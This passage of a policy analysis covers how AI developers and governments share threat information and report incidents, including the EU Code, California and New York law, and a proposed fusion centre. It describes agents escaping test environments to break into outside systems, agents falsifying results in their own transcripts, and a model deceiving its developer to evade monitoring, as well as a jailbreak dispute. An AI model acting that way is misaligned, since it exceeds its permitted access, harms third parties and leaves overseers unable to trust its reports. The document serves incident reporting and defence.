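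SAFE still seems to be a proposal. On 14 September the alliance joined the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects (Linux Foundation, 2026). In July, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) had pointed out that important companies were absent. This matters because only a handful of developers run the most capable agents in large internal tests. If they stay out, SAFE will learn about many incidents only from the victims.

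### Public threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on misuse that anyone can read, including small providers that belong to no forum. These reports can also cover fraud. OpenAI published new cases in October 2026 and Anthropic in September. Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes a similar series, and Meserole cites an edition from February 2026.

The most useful thing another provider can take from a threat report is a pattern of behaviour. After reading OpenAI's October case on the Russian influence operators, another provider could look for accounts that draft progress reports about planted articles, which it might have missed if it was searching only for propaganda. Meserole also cites a Google report from November 2025 on malware that called general-purpose models to write malicious functions as it ran. Providers could therefore look for automated requests for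 the same unusual function from many unrelated machines.

The reports are much less useful for immediate searches. Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, came out about two months after the company noticed the attacks and included no technical indicators. The fraud ring's site address, if published after a similar delay, would already have expired under the record above. The reports also tend to omit the exact prompts and the provider's detection methods, partly because the people described in the reports can read them too.

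The choice of cases is another weakness, because a report about catching foreign spies is also good publicity for the company. A smaller provider that set its priorities by these reports might spend too much time on spies and too little on investment scams. Companies could reduce this problem by adding a threat model for each case, with the likely innocent matches and an expiry date, and by sending the live indicators privately to other providers before publication.

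### Obstacles and proposed remedies

Companies mention competition law more than any other obstacle. Rivals who exchange information may be tempted to coordinate prices or shut out a competitor, so their lawyers are cautious. According to the Hindustan Times, uncertainty about the rules has limited what the companies share even on distillation. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on competition law and export controls.

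American officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. The two agencies took a position consistent with his on technical information in 2014, when they stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished indicators and defensive measures from prices, costs, customers and strategic plans.

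The fraud ring's record is clearly on the safe side of that line. A list of suspected distillers is more delicate, because it names customers who may also be competitors. If six companies banned a customer because one of them accused it of distillation, a mistaken accusation could shut that customer out of most of the market. Each company should therefore check the evidence in its own records and make its own decision. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

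Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to keep competition law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Guidance would be quicker and is probably enough for exchanging threat indicators. Legislation is easier to justify for agreements to slow the release of new models, because they limit what customers can buy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is about such agreements.

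A company that discloses that its agent broke into someone else's system may give the victim evidence for a lawsuit, and SAFE's draft offers no formal legal protection to members who disclose incidents. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but members' willingness to disclose won't really be tested until one of them has an incident that could be expensive to admit. SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and pilots who report an unintentional violation to that system can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. SAFE can't offer anything similar without help from legislators or regulators. Any protection should cover only the report, not the underlying conduct, because otherwise companies could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it.

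A sender's mistake may also harm an innocent person. If the first provider had listed the fraud trainer as a member of the ring, he might have lost his accounts at several companies without learning why. Senders can make such mistakes less likely by stating how confident they are and what innocent activity matches the same signs. Recipients should also be able to tell a banned user that outside information contributed to the ban, so that he can appeal to the company that supplied it.

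Privacy law restricts what companies can put in a record, especially in Europe, where data about suspected crimes receives special protection. The simplest remedy is to share descriptions of behaviour and leave out identities. When companies do need to compare identifiers, they can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows them which entries appear on both lists without revealing the rest. It works well for telephone numbers or email addresses that the same people use at both companies. A dishonest company could still add guesses to its list to find out whether a particular person is on the other list, so the companies would also need to limit and log the comparisons.

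Some information, such as a jailbreak that still works, is dangerous if it leaks, and a leak becomes more likely as more companies receive it. If each recipient independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 percent with 6 recipients and 91 percent with 120. The Forum's small membership therefore makes sharing jailbreaks safer, but it excludes developers whose models may have the same weakness. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. A sender could also warn the developers of affected models first and, once they have fixed the weakness, give a wider group only a description of it.

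## Exchanging threat information with governments

Other developers can close the fraud ring's accounts, but they can't arrest the operators or order a bank to freeze the money. Governments can do both if someone tells them about the ring. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 distinguishes three kinds of contact that people often confuse: information sharing, incident reporting and incident response.

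Suppose a developer is testing an agent that escapes its test environment and gets into a hotel chain's booking system. A month earlier, the developer had told officials that its agents sometimes look for ways out of their tests. This was an example of information sharing, which is continuing, usually voluntary and meant to benefit both sides. Incident reporting happens after the break-in, when the developer sends an authority a formal notice because the event meets a legal definition. Incident response is the urgent work of stopping the agent, finding out what it reached and helping the hotel chain recover. The developer's own staff lead this work, but outside investigators or government agencies may join in.

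### The case for and against legal duties

The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, could have this effect. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Suppose a competitor warns a developer that its agents have been escaping through a particular software flaw, and the developer then finds a serious case in its own logs. Some lawyers might prefer that their company not receive such a warning, because it could lead to a discovery that the company must report.

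However, the developer would have had the same duty if it had found the case by itself, and the public doesn't benefit from the developer not knowing about it. The Forum's warning is more persuasive for tentative findings. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model could help with a dangerous pathogen may not write this down if she expects a regulator to treat it as an admission.

The opposing view is that voluntary channels let companies choose what officials learn. A company will probably be more willing to tell officials about foreign spies it has caught than about a break-in by its own AI agent. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for making reports compulsory in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

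The Forum accepts that some reports should be mandatory, but it wants narrow definitions tied to concrete harms. This is partly self-interest, because its members are the companies that would have to report. The practical concern is also fair, because broad definitions could produce a large volume of minor reports. If ten developers each reported 200 minor anomalies a month, and an official needed two hours to read each report, the authority would need about 25 full-time staff to read them. The Forum doesn't offer its own channel as a substitute, and said in its slides for a NIST workshop in May that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

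### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act came into force on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It requires reports "without undue delay", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, but doesn't set a deadline in days. The voluntary Code of Practice adds specific deadlines.

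| Law or code | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that have signed it | Serious incidents to which their model led, directly or indirectly | The same | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
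| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

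Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty does not cover the general-purpose models discussed here.

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way, as a comparison with Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* confirms. It can be any of four things:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
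- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

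### Three events under these rules

| Event | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A provider bans the fraud ring | Probably no report | No report |
| An agent in a test enters the hotel chain's system | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious | No report, unless the agent also deceived its developer as described above |
| Logs show that another agent found the same way in but stopped | No separate report | No report, with the same exception |

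The fraud ring is far below the American thresholds. At $144,000 a month, it would need almost 580 years to take $1 billion, and the laws count only single incidents. As noted earlier, ordinary fraud probably falls outside the Code. If the Code did apply, the provider would have to judge whether the losses were "serious harm to property", for which the Code gives no amount. If a victim killed himself over his losses, the provider would also have to consider the ten-day rule for deaths, since the Code covers indirect involvement. Even if no report is required, the provider can voluntarily report the ring to the police or a consumer authority.

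The laws differ most on the break-in at the hotel chain. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes cyberattacks among serious breaches and covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. A developer that has signed the Code would therefore probably have to report the break-in, although the Code doesn't define "serious". In California the developer wouldn't have to report it, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was small. The Hugging Face attack is less clear-cut under American law, because some of the agents falsified results in their own transcripts. A hacking test isn't designed to elicit that kind of deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. The developer would still have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

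The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A developer doesn't have to report a near miss by itself, but if it later reports a related incident, it should include any pattern of near misses that its monitoring found. This is a reasonable compromise, but officials usually learn about the warning signs after the harm. Developers could instead send a short summary of near misses every three months. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use on roughly that schedule, so the extra work would be modest.

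All the deadlines depend on what the developer knows. Anthropic found its April 2026 break-ins only in late July, so even a five-day deadline would have produced a report months after they happened. A company that never searches its logs may never have anything to report. The Code partly addresses this by committing signatories to keep track of relevant information and to check outside sources, such as police reports and the media. New York's reference to a "reasonable belief" also makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by saying its investigation isn't finished.

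The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. These rules mostly avoid that problem. Under the Code, developers can leave the analysis of causes for later reports. Those are due at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. California and New York let developers amend their first report.

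### What happens to a report

The American reports contain little that another company could use. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Reports under the Code should contain much more, including the chain of events, the inputs that contributed to it and any safeguards that failed. None of these rules requires a list of indicators that other developers could look for in their own records.

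Other developers may also wait a long time to hear about an incident. California's office will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028. If a developer reports a new kind of attack to California's office in February 2027, the office might not mention it publicly until January 2028. Both offices must review the reports they receive, but neither law sets a deadline for warning anyone else, which supports the Forum's point that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond.

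Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, which protects details that an attacker could use. But New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, lists New York's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and $1 million is about two hours of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Bad publicity or lawsuits by victims are probably a bigger threat to large developers than these fines.

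### What governments can offer in return

Governments sometimes know who the dangerous users are when a provider cannot tell from its own records. Suppose 400 accounts at one provider ask how to clean a type of fermenter that both brewers and makers of biological weapons use. An intelligence agency knows that a foreign weapons programme buys its equipment through one small trading company. If the agency shares the company's name and only three of the 400 accounts mention it, the provider's reviewers can start with those three.

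The agency may have learned the company's name from an informant, and a sudden ban on three accounts could expose him. Agencies often deal with this by writing a "tear line", a version of a report that leaves out the most secret details so that more people can read it. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects few company employees to get security clearances, all of them US citizens. Most safety staff would therefore depend on tear lines and be unable to check the original evidence, so they should treat an official tip like a competitor's indicator, as a reason to review an account.

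Governments can also test models, mainly through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute. An institute can try one company's jailbreak on several competitors' models and tell each company only its own result. With secure computers and staff who have security clearances, it could also test whether a model can produce information about weapons that officials can't legally share with the developer.

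Officials are also often better placed than the provider to warn a target. If a provider notices that someone is using its model to study a water company's control system, it may not know whom to call, and the water company may mistake an unexpected email for a scam. A national cybersecurity agency usually has the right contact. It may also know that three other water companies have had the same problem, which would be evidence that the activity is part of a campaign.

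### The dispute over Mythos 5 and the proposed fusion centre

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, a model with advanced cyber abilities, and Fable 5, a version of it with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. After the two sides reached an agreement, Anthropic restored access on 30 June. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency now at the research organisation GovAI, describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along, without agreed facts.

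Her account is short, and she uses it to support her own proposal, so it is weak evidence that missing information caused the dispute. A joint test might have settled whether Anthropic's description was fair, which it would have been if the jailbreak had worked on 4 of 200 dangerous requests, but not if it had worked on 150. The two sides could still have agreed on the number and disagreed about whether 4 was too many, or whether the government should be able to withdraw a model for that reason.

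In July Hersman proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and company staff would combine intelligence with what developers see in their records. It would assess threats, test models on classified computers, give companies a regular channel for reporting malicious users, and pass on warnings in a crisis. She wanted to start with biological risks, because companies and agencies already have ways to exchange information about cyberattacks but almost none for biology. A presidential memorandum of 5 June had given agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies, and she wanted the agencies to include the centre in that work.

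Companies would supply patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and replies, findings about what their models can do, and evidence of foreign misuse, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Regulators and police could not use the shared data to punish anyone, and companies that took part in good faith would get some protection from liability. Hersman points out that export-control law can make it a crime to pass on certain findings about weapons, so it may be safest today for a company to say nothing. A centre with clear legal authority could remove that obstacle, though she thinks this may need new legislation.

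### Surveillance, secrecy and political use

The limits on user data protect people less than they seem to, because a prompt can identify its writer without giving a name, as the description of the choir treasurer did. Officials will also want names eventually, because they can't stop a weapons programme without knowing who runs it. Hersman calls for strong civil-liberties protections and cites the National Counterterrorism Center as a model for handling information about "U.S. persons". She doesn't explain when officials would need a warrant to identify a user, or what protection foreign users would have.

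The barrier between the centre and the police would be hard to maintain. If the centre learned of a planned attack, it would have to tell the police, so the rules need an exception for emergencies. If that exception were vague, it could come to cover ordinary crime, and police could then learn about private conversations through the centre without asking a judge.

Secrecy would make mistakes hard to correct. A scientist who lost her account because of a classified tip might never learn why, so she couldn't explain that her fermenter was for brewing beer. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the centre had prevented any attacks or merely collected data. The centre could publish how many tips it sent, how many led to a ban, and how many users officials later identified, without disclosing individual cases.

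The June dispute makes political misuse easier to imagine. Hersman herself calls the government's conduct "seemingly punitive and arbitrary". The centre would give the same government a detailed account of each company's weaknesses, which it could use to pressure a company that had criticised it. Her proposal that government and companies run the centre together might protect the companies, but it doesn't give users a representative. An inspector who could read the classified files and report to Congress would be a better check.

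With these additions, a small centre for biological threats seems defensible, because the possible harm is very large and it would involve few users. The case for extending it to cybercrime or fraud is much weaker, because those threats involve many more ordinary users and companies can already share most of the useful indicators without classified information.

### Exchange between AI institutes

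Hersman thinks a joint international centre would take too long to negotiate. She prefers links between national bodies, starting with the American and British institutes, and refers to the international network of AI safety institutes that began with the 2024 Seoul summit. Australia, Canada and New Zealand could join later through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, if the members can solve the export-control problems.

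Leaks are the main danger in a wider network. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions, and perhaps answers, that a hostile reader would want. A leak can also make the test less accurate. Suppose institutes share 200 dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and 40 of them end up in a developer's training data. If the model learns to refuse all 40 but refuses only 60 percent of the rest, it will score 68 percent and look safer than it is.

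Institutes can reduce both risks by sharing their methods and results while each writes its own questions. Doing so would also show whether a finding holds up when another institute tests it. The full questions could stay between pairs of countries that already exchange secrets. According to Hersman, most states know much less about these weapons than the US and Britain do, and have limited access to frontier models. A wide network is therefore likely to work better for unwanted behaviour by agents, which any competent institute can study, than for weapons.

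### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the US and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in terminology. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses the usual term. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement left out when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose.

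The US and Chinese governments were still developing their direct alert channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

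Specialists disagree about what should trigger a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would produce more messages but let the two sides practise on small incidents before a dangerous one. VOA also reports a cross-border case in which Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

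Triolo adds that both governments first need laws that make large AI companies report serious incidents to them. The American state laws don't meet this need. If the hotel chain in the earlier example were in Shanghai, the developer would probably have no duty to tell California or New York, and the federal government might have nothing to pass on. If the developer had signed the EU's Code, EU officials could learn of the break-in before American federal officials did.

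The receiving government also has to decide whether to believe that the other side's agent entered its system by accident, since a government would say the same after a deliberate attack. Logs could support the claim, but they might also reveal how the model works or how the developer tests it, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first message could leave most of that out, because it would need only the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the systems it reached and a way to confirm that it had stopped. The receiving government could compare all of these with its own records.
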